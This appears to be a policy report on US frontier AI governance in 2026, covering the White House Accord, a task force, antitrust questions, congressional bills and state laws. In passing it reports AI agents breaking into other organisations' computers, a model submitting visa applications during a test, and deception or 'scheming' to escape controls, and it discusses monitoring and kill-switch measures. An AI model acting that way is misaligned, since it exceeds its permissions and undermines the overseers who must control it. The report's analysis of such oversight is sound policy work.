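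Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise among competitors to delay their next models looks like a promise to limit output, which is a standard antitrust offence. Good intentions are a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had barred its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law does not let competitors decide that competition is too dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down because competition was making them careless would be making much the same argument.

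Sharing methods for testing a model or warning one another about a new kind of attack carries much less legal risk than agreeing to a delay, because companies can usually do these things without limiting what anyone sells. This may be why Altman could support the slowdown and still say that safety work need not wait for a waiver. He is right about tests and warnings, but an agreed delay may need one.

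On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The case looks weak if public statements are their only evidence. Executives can share an opinion without agreeing to act on it, and courts broadly protect people who ask the government for regulation. But private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses, so even a weak case gives company lawyers a reason to discourage joint plans.

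It also shows why a friendly administration may not be enough. The Justice Department can tell companies that it does not intend to sue them, but their customers could still sue. An exemption passed by Congress would prevent those suits. The president could offer narrower protection without Congress under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the law on which Biden based his reporting rule. Section 708 gives companies an antitrust defence when they join a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors for national defence, and federal officials used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Officials would have to show that AI safety met the law's conditions.

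Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would work well for sharing test results. It would help less with an agreed delay, because a company's main worry there is a lawsuit from someone other than the regulator.

### A slowdown with China

Trump said he refused because he did not want to give up the lead over China. That is an argument against the US slowing down alone, but it is much weaker against a slowdown that includes China, and Amodei had asked for negotiations with authoritarian governments as well as common standards among democracies.

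Xi Jinping was due to visit the United States later in September, and the Associated Press expected him and Trump to discuss AI. Trump's public position left little to negotiate about. On 25 September, Gold (2026) reported in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and argued that this put him at odds even with Xi.

Any agreement would have to let each government check on the other. The largest training runs need big data centres that are hard to hide, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether the computers inside are training a stronger model or serving customers. An official who expected China to cheat could therefore reject a joint slowdown without thinking the warnings were a hoax. Trump instead said in Ireland that the dangers would not happen.

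### The White House Accord

On 29 September, two weeks after the "hoax" call, Trump hosted the heads of the leading AI companies for lunch at the White House. He then published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his new name for AI). Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed Biden's voluntary commitments in 2023, did not. Trump signed as president and called the document "almost like a constitution", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

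The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of controls, which Mascellino describes:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks. The company should also ensure that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
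2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the problems get fixed.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the signatories accepted them whether or not that happens.

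The official position changed. In the 2025 Action Plan, the White House focused mainly on people misusing AI and on foreign governments, and the June order covers only a model's ability to carry out cyber operations. Trump had now signed a document about models that break into systems without being asked. He had also endorsed checks during training, although they do not limit how capable a model may become.

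On paper, the accord is also stricter than the 2023 commitments, because signatories are supposed to fix the problems they find. Under the 2023 commitments, a company could find a serious problem and release its model anyway. But the four layers do not set a result that a model must achieve before release, or require companies to fix problems before release. A company could therefore release a model, fix a serious problem later and reasonably say that it had complied.

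Large companies already check their accounts in much this way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and a committee of the board, but the law backs those checks. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison, and the act also created a board to inspect audit firms. The accord carries no penalty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

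"No penalty" may be a slight overstatement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against businesses that deceive consumers, which could include a firm that advertised an audit it never had. But in 2025 the administration looked for FTC investigations of AI companies to drop, so the threat is weak. Fear of another letter like the one Anthropic received in June is probably a stronger incentive.

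The five questions from the first section show how the accord differs from the June order.

| Question | Executive Order 14409 (June) | White House Accord (September) |
|---|---|---|
| What would it slow? | Possibly a release, through up to 30 days of government access | Nothing directly; a company might delay a model to fix a problem |
| Which risk? | A model's hacking abilities | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into systems unasked |
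| What triggers action? | A score on a classified test | Training or deploying a frontier model |
| Who bears the burden of proof? | Officials, who have to spot the danger in the time they have | The company, which has to satisfy its own auditor and board |
| Does it bind? | Not on paper; refusing might bring export controls | Not in law; the White House can apply pressure |

The fourth answer is further from the strong precautionary principle than it looks. That principle requires a company to satisfy someone who can say no. A board committee can say no if its members are willing, but they also owe a duty to shareholders, who may lose money from a delay. The company also chooses and pays the outside auditor.

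The same day, according to Basu, the New York Times reported that senior people at OpenAI had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' computers. If so, self-policing failed even though OpenAI already had something like the accord's first two layers, since its staff had noticed a danger and warned about it. The outside auditor and the board committee are meant for this situation. Whether they help depends on whether warnings reach them and how far they are willing to act against a profitable product.

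Amodei signed the accord but told reporters that it was only "a start". Sacks treated it as a success and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The accord matches his advice of 13 September quite closely, because companies take precautions without a government order. It gives Amodei the outside scrutiny he wanted, but not the slowdown or the waiver.

Meeting regularly to set standards also exposes the signatories to some of the legal risk that the waiver would have removed, because the president's signature does not protect them from a private antitrust suit. They should be fairly safe as long as they keep to audits and tests, but they have a good reason to avoid discussing delays to models.

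### A new official word for AI

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an order telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents but exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. Trump had first suggested the name in a speech at the United Nations, where he complained that the old name implied something fake. His social media followers then preferred it to "superior intelligence" in a poll.

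The order does not change what the law covers. As Dickey also notes in *AI by any other name?*, SI for now means whatever federal law already defines as AI. Kratsios had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the statutory one.

The change makes official statements harder to interpret. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities, and some of them want governments to forbid it. The government now uses the word for all AI, including programs that sort mail. An official who promises American leadership in super intelligence may mean only that American companies should sell more software, and a ban on superintelligence would literally be a ban on all AI. Anyone comparing statements from before and after September has to check which meaning the speaker intends.

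Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies had not complied and were still saying "AI" in December, although Trump had called people who avoid his term "the enemy". The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, was renamed CAISSI in 2026.

On 4 December, while explaining why he liked the new name, Trump said that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that people had to be "a little bit careful" with it. This was much more cautious than "a hoax", but it was an aside about a word and committed him to nothing. The deadlines his officials had published the day before are better evidence of what the White House wanted.

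### The task force

At the signing, Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools. On 4 October he instead announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. He said its purpose was to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect the interests of all Americans, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it and reports to Trump and Wiles. The vice chairs are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. Vance and Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

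*White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), a news agency report in Deccan Chronicle, lists preventing overregulation as another of the task force's aims. The task force must therefore guard against both dangerous AI and excessive rules, much as CAISI had to test American models and defend American companies from foreign regulators. Ferguson's membership matters for the antitrust question because the FTC, which he chairs, enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department. The FTC probably won't act against companies for meeting under an accord that its chairman helps to run, though the companies' customers can still sue.

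The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. This started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. The task force asked the president's council of science advisers to report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, on biosecurity, and on "model control and accountability", according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The third subject includes the question, raised by the summer's break-ins, of whether developers can control what they build.

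If Amodei's warning of six to 12 months was right, the dangerous period could begin in mid-March 2027, a month after the task force is due to finish. That would leave very little time to write a rule, let alone pass a law. Officials who thought the warning exaggerated would see no reason to hurry.

The task force's leaders did warn the companies that week that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Their first case concerned an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Clayton and Cairncross are to run a working group on the accord.

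At the same meeting, the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules. It was demanding prompt reports without creating a legal duty to make them. Biden's rule had created such a duty and would have given officials notice before a large training run. Under Michael's system, officials would learn of an incident only afterwards, though the report would at least concern an actual failure.

### Dates for the promises

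The accord had no timetable. The task force agreed one with the companies after meeting them, and the White House published it on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates. By 31 December, each company should have an internal team to monitor model safety, an external auditor under contract and a published roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

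Dates make it easier to see who has kept a promise. A journalist can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor, whereas nobody could have said when the undated accord was broken. The commitments still require little. A company must hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards to audit, and it writes those standards itself. The auditor has no deadline, so a company could meet all of its own deadlines and release several new models before anyone outside had assessed its controls.

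Three days before the timetable appeared, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The White House's timetable includes no such limit. Its commitments all concern how companies check their models, so a company can honour them while training the most capable system it can afford.

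### The arguments for and against the White House

The administration's case against slowing down centres on China. In the June order, published in the Federal Register, Trump wrote that the United States leads because of its talented industry and because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". If the country that wins the AI race gains a lasting military and economic advantage, a pause that let China overtake the United States could be more dangerous than the accidents it prevented. Audits seem to avoid this trade-off, since a company can train its next model while someone checks its controls.

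The accord was also quick, with Trump getting signatures 17 days after Amodei's essay, while Congress rarely passes a major law in under a year and a half. A voluntary arrangement is easier than a law to change as the technology changes, which matters when nobody yet knows how best to audit a frontier model. At the signing, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). If a company behaves recklessly, officials can still use export controls, as they showed in June.

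Critics reply that the White House is nearly alone. Gold calls it and its allies "lonely" in insisting that development must accelerate without government ground rules. Stanciuc points out that the companies that asked for a slowdown build most of the American models in the race with China. They presumably understand how a slowdown would hurt them. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. A majority can be wrong about a technical risk, but the poll makes it hard to dismiss the demand as a scheme by a few executives.

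Others object to relying on promises. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a Newsweek commentary which argued that morality is a poor way to regulate frontier AI and isn't what people first associate with corporate boardrooms. Even a well-meaning company loses business to a less careful one if it holds back a model, and nothing in the accord penalises the less careful company.

The rivalry with China does not explain why the accord should be voluntary. If audits can run without delaying development, a law requiring the same audits would not delay it either, and it would also cover Microsoft, Amazon and any other company that had not signed. The administration's better argument is that a law passed now might lock in a bad auditing method for years. Congress could largely avoid this by requiring audits and letting an agency set and revise the method. Trump and his advisers would then worry that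 the agency might tighten the rules, as they had worried about Biden's order, because they object more to giving an official the power to demand audits than to the audits themselves.

### The cryptographic findings

In early December the government had to respond to a danger that Anthropic and OpenAI had found. While testing unreleased models, the two companies had separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the government first, then announced the discovery publicly on 5 December in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and said that the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers.

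Officials responded by speeding up defences. On 2 December the NSA urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. American officials also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own move forward to the first half of 2027.

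This was a sensible response to the weaknesses themselves, because they were in the algorithms before any AI found them and holding back the two companies' models would not repair any network. Officials who favour speed can also fairly argue that it was better for American companies to find and report the flaws than for a hostile government to find them and keep quiet.

But the two companies made their discoveries separately, which suggests that another developer with a similarly capable model could do the same. Network operators need time to replace their cryptography, and every advance in AI may shorten the time they have. Slower development would clearly help them, provided it applied to everyone who might find the flaws. If only American companies slowed down, a foreign developer might find the flaws before the operators had finished.

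## What Congress and the states have said and done

Neither the White House Accord nor the June order would bind a later president. Only a statute could create a lasting federal duty to test frontier models, license them or pause their training. Congress had passed no such statute by 4 December 2026, when Hashim, Irwin and Ford counted three serious frontier AI bills awaiting action (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

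The lack of a law is weak evidence of what most members of Congress think. A bill needs a majority in the House, usually 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. A committee chair can also stop a bill by never scheduling it.

### Two years of study

In September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, began a series of nine closed forums with executives, researchers and critics of the industry. Musk, Zuckerberg and Altman attended the first. Schumer said afterwards that everyone in the room had raised a hand when he asked whether the government should play a role in regulating AI. One of the last forums dealt with doomsday scenarios.

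Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap in May 2024. Their most definite request was for at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research, the figure the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had proposed in 2021. They were tentative about frontier models, asking committees to work out when the law should require testing before release.

The House had its own task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, led by two Californians, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu. In December 2024 the task force advised Congress to legislate in small steps and to rely on the agencies that already regulate each industry. It found limited evidence for restricting open models, much as the Commerce Department had that summer.

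Within two years, both men proposed much stronger measures. In July 2026, Obernolte introduced a bill that would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a dangerous model, and Lieu introduced one that would let the Department of Homeland Security order models shut down.

### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Cruz, by then chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, tied a version of it to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year compromise with him, then abandoned it and moved to strike the clause. On 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Cruz voted against his own proposal, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

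The vote showed that senators would not override state laws without replacing them. It is much weaker evidence of caution about frontier models. Blackburn was mainly concerned about children and about musicians whose voices AI can clone, and many governors were defending their states' authority. Once the clause was sure to lose, its supporters also had little reason to vote for it.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill and failed, and Trump then signed his December order against state laws. The next serious attempt to override state laws would have imposed federal duties in exchange. In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still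 have regulated how people use AI. Trahan's office said the draft would have "federalized" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the draft. The sponsors narrowed its override of state laws over the next seven weeks, and the group endorsed the result, according to a statement from Trahan carried by Capitol Releases. By December none of the three leading bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues called a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

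### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California and New York place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Such a developer must publish a safety framework, a document that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. California's law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, where fines reach $1 million for a first violation. California also protects employees who report dangers. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo an independent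 audit every year, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls a first among the states.

These laws require disclosure. They do not limit how fast a company may improve its models or how much computation it may use, and no official has to approve a training run or a release. Each company writes its own framework and can choose how much risk to accept, so a developer that promised very little would comply if it kept its promise.

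California can still fine a company that breaks its own published framework, so a voluntary promise in the framework is close to a legal duty until the company removes it. If the company weakens the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons.

The states' incident rules have a gap that matters after the break-ins of summer 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with the June draft in Congress and notes that the states' definition of a critical safety incident requires actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. The states also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape controls. An AI agent that broke into another company's servers without causing such harm or deceiving its developer might therefore go unreported. The bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July would cover any loss of control.

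The governors of California and New York have accepted transparency requirements but rejected rules that could have kept a model off the market. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature put a similar ban in the RAISE Act in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the ban's removal and brought the law closer to California's transparency law.

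### Bills that would require caution

Three bills from before the September slowdown call show how differently members of Congress would use federal power.

| Bill | Trigger | Main duty | Enforcer | Fate by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (September 2025) | Training with more than 10^26 operations | Take part in federal testing; hand over code, data and model weights on request | Energy Department; fines of at least $1 million a day | Sent to the Senate Commerce Committee; not passed |
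| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Training with more than 10^26 operations; duties grow with revenue and spending | Safety frameworks, audits and incident reports; outside verification for the largest developers | Commerce Department and attorneys general; fines of up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order | Sent to House committees; Trahan has since revised it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | Being a powerful frontier model | Build in an off switch that people control | Department of Homeland Security | Not passed |

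The first bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), comes from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. It would bar developers from deploying a large model unless they joined a testing programme and handed over what the energy secretary asked for. This resembles a licensing law, but the bill doesn't require models to pass the tests, so a company could release one that had done badly.

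Within 360 days the secretary would have to recommend permanent federal oversight, including licensing requirements, so a stricter system might follow. The programme would also draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. Hawley and Blumenthal would test for far more than the cyber abilities that the June order covers, including "scheming", in which an AI system deceives the people who run it. But their definition of loss of control is too loose, because it includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, as ordinary chatbots often do. Testers would therefore have to separate trivial failures from dangerous ones.

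The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, including training, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, so the secretary could halt work for up to 135 days before needing a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order.

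Outside verifiers would supply much of the evidence. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire one. The verifier would judge whether the company's precautions made a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is the ordinary cost-benefit test rather than the strong precautionary principle. The verifier would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent danger. The company would pay the verifier, as it pays its auditor under the White House Accord, but the Commerce Department would license and oversee the verifier.

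The bill would also restrain officials by making an emergency order the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The order would have to give reasons and conditions for lifting it. Anthropic received neither reasons nor conditions in June 2026. Had the bill been law then, Commerce could still have argued that its letter rested on a different ground, the use of the models by foreign military intelligence.

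Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, unveiled the kill switch bill on 23 July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A switch could stop an attack by agents running on a developer's own computers if somebody noticed in time, but it would do little against an open model that other people had already downloaded.

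A more modest proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how well AI systems can develop their successors. The Office of Rep. Whitesides says the bill responds to the July letter from AI company employees about controlling the pace of development, which had more than 1,300 signatures. Officials could hardly set a limit on self-improvement without this monitoring, though monitoring alone would not slow development.

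### What party leaders said in September

Three days after Amodei called for a slowdown, House Speaker Mike Johnson gave an answer close to Sacks's. He said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that the companies could regulate themselves: "They don't need the government to tell them to slow it down." He argued that the country would lose its lead over China if it imposed a moratorium on development, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). None of the three bills was a moratorium, so this argument did not address what their sponsors had proposed.

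Senate Republicans were less united. Tillis rejected Trump's description of the danger as a hoax, but he wanted the industry to write its own rules first and Congress to put some of them into law later. Hawley welcomed the administration's informal testing of some models and wanted a law to make sure it continued. John Thune, the majority leader, was working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. His deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote on any solution.

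Democrats agreed more on the need for rules than on which rules to pass. Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, cited Trahan's work as an example of the party's efforts, although some Democrats disliked that her bill would override state laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted strong federal standards and independent testing, and opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. Trahan said her bill would put AI safety "out in the open where the public can see it", unlike the June framework, which the administration did not publish even after senators asked about it.

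CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* that some House Democrats had asked Johnson to delay the coming recess until Congress passed safeguards. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Johnson had signalled the House would leave for six weeks without acting.

The best chance of a law that year was in the Senate, where Cruz had joined the talks with Klobuchar. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state laws. This was a surprising bill for Cruz to negotiate, since in 2023 he had attacked a rule that required only reports. But the senators disagreed about how far to go. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety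 talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled. Cruz said he was frustrated and that his committee could not take up a bill until after the election.

Trump signed the White House Accord the same day. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Johnson joined him and the company heads at the White House and promised "steady hands" but no legislation.

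Also on 29 September, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. The bill would require companies to test new models for safety before releasing them. Cruz blocked the request, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. His objection does not show how the other 98 senators would have voted. He may have opposed mandatory testing or wanted to protect his own negotiations.

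Warner's position had become stricter. When Trump signed the June order, Warner praised its commitment to testing and wanted the NSA to lead evaluations in voluntary partnerships with developers (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*). Hawley had already said that month that reporting and monitoring should be mandatory. By September, after a summer of break-ins, Warner was seeking a legal requirement too.

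### After the November elections

Democrats won control of Congress in November and take over in January 2027. They will decide which bills reach a vote and choose the committee chairs, so Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee. Lieu had already proposed creating a bipartisan select committee on AI if Democrats won the House. But Democrats will need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump can veto any bill they pass. Bills that have not become law lapse when the old Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors must reintroduce them.

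The proposals became stricter within a month of the vote. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues note that the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, though she said the two were still talking.

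The third bill, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, is the only one with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. The models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

It is also the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development. CAISI could require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources that go into a model. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would need a finding that a particular model poses an imminent danger, but these limits could apply before any such model existed.

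Getting from one Republican sponsor to 60 votes in the Senate will be hard. The two parties agree more easily on keeping technology from China, and in the first week of December members of both angrily questioned Nvidia's Huang about the diversion of its chips there. Democrats also want to prevent AI's worst harms, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

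If the SAFE AI Act became law, the commerce secretary would almost immediately gain the power to issue emergency halting orders, but most of the other measures would not apply for 18 months. If Trump signed the bill in July 2027, they would begin in January 2029, the month he leaves office.

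## Who and what shapes the government's position

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, so a fairly small number of people in the executive branch decide most of the government's position. Some of their procedure is public, but outsiders have had to rely largely on leaks to learn about the decisions that mattered most in 2026.

### How a draft becomes a position

An executive order usually begins in a White House office, where staff write a draft and show it to the departments that would carry it out. Executive Order 11030, which President Kennedy signed in 1962, sets the formal procedure after that. The draft goes to the White House budget office, which collects comments from agencies. If the budget director approves, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel checks on the attorney general's behalf that the order is lawful. The president can then sign, change or drop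 it. Nobody has to consult the public, and a president can skip steps because the procedure is itself set only by an executive order.

The process for making a binding agency rule is more open. An agency generally has to publish its proposal, invite comments and consider them before it issues the final rule, as Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. The budget office reviews the more important rules and keeps a public log of its meetings with outsiders about them. Biden's Commerce Department had begun this process for its quarterly reporting rule when he left office.

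Officials writing a report or a strategy can consult as many or as few people as they like. In 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency took comments on open models online, by mail and by telephone. According to *Lost in Translation* (2025), which compares AI consultations in three countries, all three governments relied heavily on their own websites to reach people. That favours people who already follow federal notices, many of whom are paid to do so.

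| Instrument | Who drafts it | Does the public get a say? | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | A White House office | No | The signed text; earlier drafts only if someone leaks them |
| Agency rule | The agency | Usually | The proposal, the comments and the agency's reply |
| Strategy document | White House offices | If officials choose to ask | The final document, sometimes the comments |
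| Export-control letter to one company | The Commerce Department | No | Nothing, unless someone publishes the letter |
| Classified test of hacking abilities | The NSA and other agencies | No | Nothing |

Anyone can comment on a proposed rule, but influencing a draft order requires a contact inside the government. RAND's staff had such contacts in 2023, and so did the technology companies that pressed for a shorter review of new models in May 2026. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that officials and companies were developing secret safety measures together, while lawmakers attacked the strategy as ad hoc. Congressional hearings are public, but few people testify at them. A Senate subcommittee held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses in total, according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance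 of AI* (2026).

### Studies of company influence

Officials need companies to explain the technology, so some industry influence is unavoidable and even useful. Researchers use "regulatory capture" more broadly than Sacks does, to mean any case where that influence produces a policy that serves the industry at the public's expense.

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They showed each expert a list of ways companies might sway policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13, funding of academic research in 10, and control over information in nine. Only four experts said donations and gifts were already important.

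Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. They mainly feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules to affect competition, the danger that Vance and Sacks stress. One of them thought the idea of regulatory barriers to entry hardly applied when a training run costs a billion dollars, since that cost already keeps most competitors out.

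These numbers count opinions and don't measure how much any method changed a policy. Wei and colleagues interviewed nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The only two interviewees they class as government were a current and a former congressional aide, so the study is a poor guide to the White House. Wei was also a fellow at RAND, which had helped shape the 2023 order. The interviews took place a year before Trump returned to office.

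In a newer study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles for 27 patterns of corporate capture. The articles covered the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The researchers found 249 cases, and one of the most common kinds involved the argument that regulation stifles innovation.

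Vance made that argument at the French summit, but a count of articles cannot show where he got it. Vought had told agencies something similar in 2020, and politicians who favour free markets can conclude that rules have costs without being lobbied.

Tran and colleagues tested the more specific suspicion that companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal consultations about AI and counted the sources each cited. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited about eight times as much research as businesses did.

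Companies may leave the detailed work to their trade associations, which cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual firms. Tran and colleagues also measured only what people submitted, not what officials did with it. Even an official reply is weak evidence of influence, because in an analysis they cite of 854 federal rules, about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

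### Ten thousand comments on the Action Plan

The Trump administration ran its largest public consultation on AI between 6 February and 15 March 2025, before it wrote the Action Plan. Lynne Parker, a senior official in the White House science office, called it the "first step in securing and advancing American AI dominance" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy*). The government had therefore chosen its goal before reading any comments, and was asking how to reach it.

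The government published 10,068 responses. For *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to sort them by type of author and outlook, and read 45 of them closely themselves. They discarded 485 as unserious, off-topic or too vague. Of the rest, 16 came from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and their investors, and 9,318 from what the paper calls civil society.

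The technology companies mostly wanted American leadership and light regulation, and several asked for a federal law to override state ones. Anthropic was the main exception, asking for compulsory testing if there was evidence that AI systems posed critical risks to national security. Civil society groups put more weight on safety, accountability and copyright, and some respondents wanted development to stop altogether.

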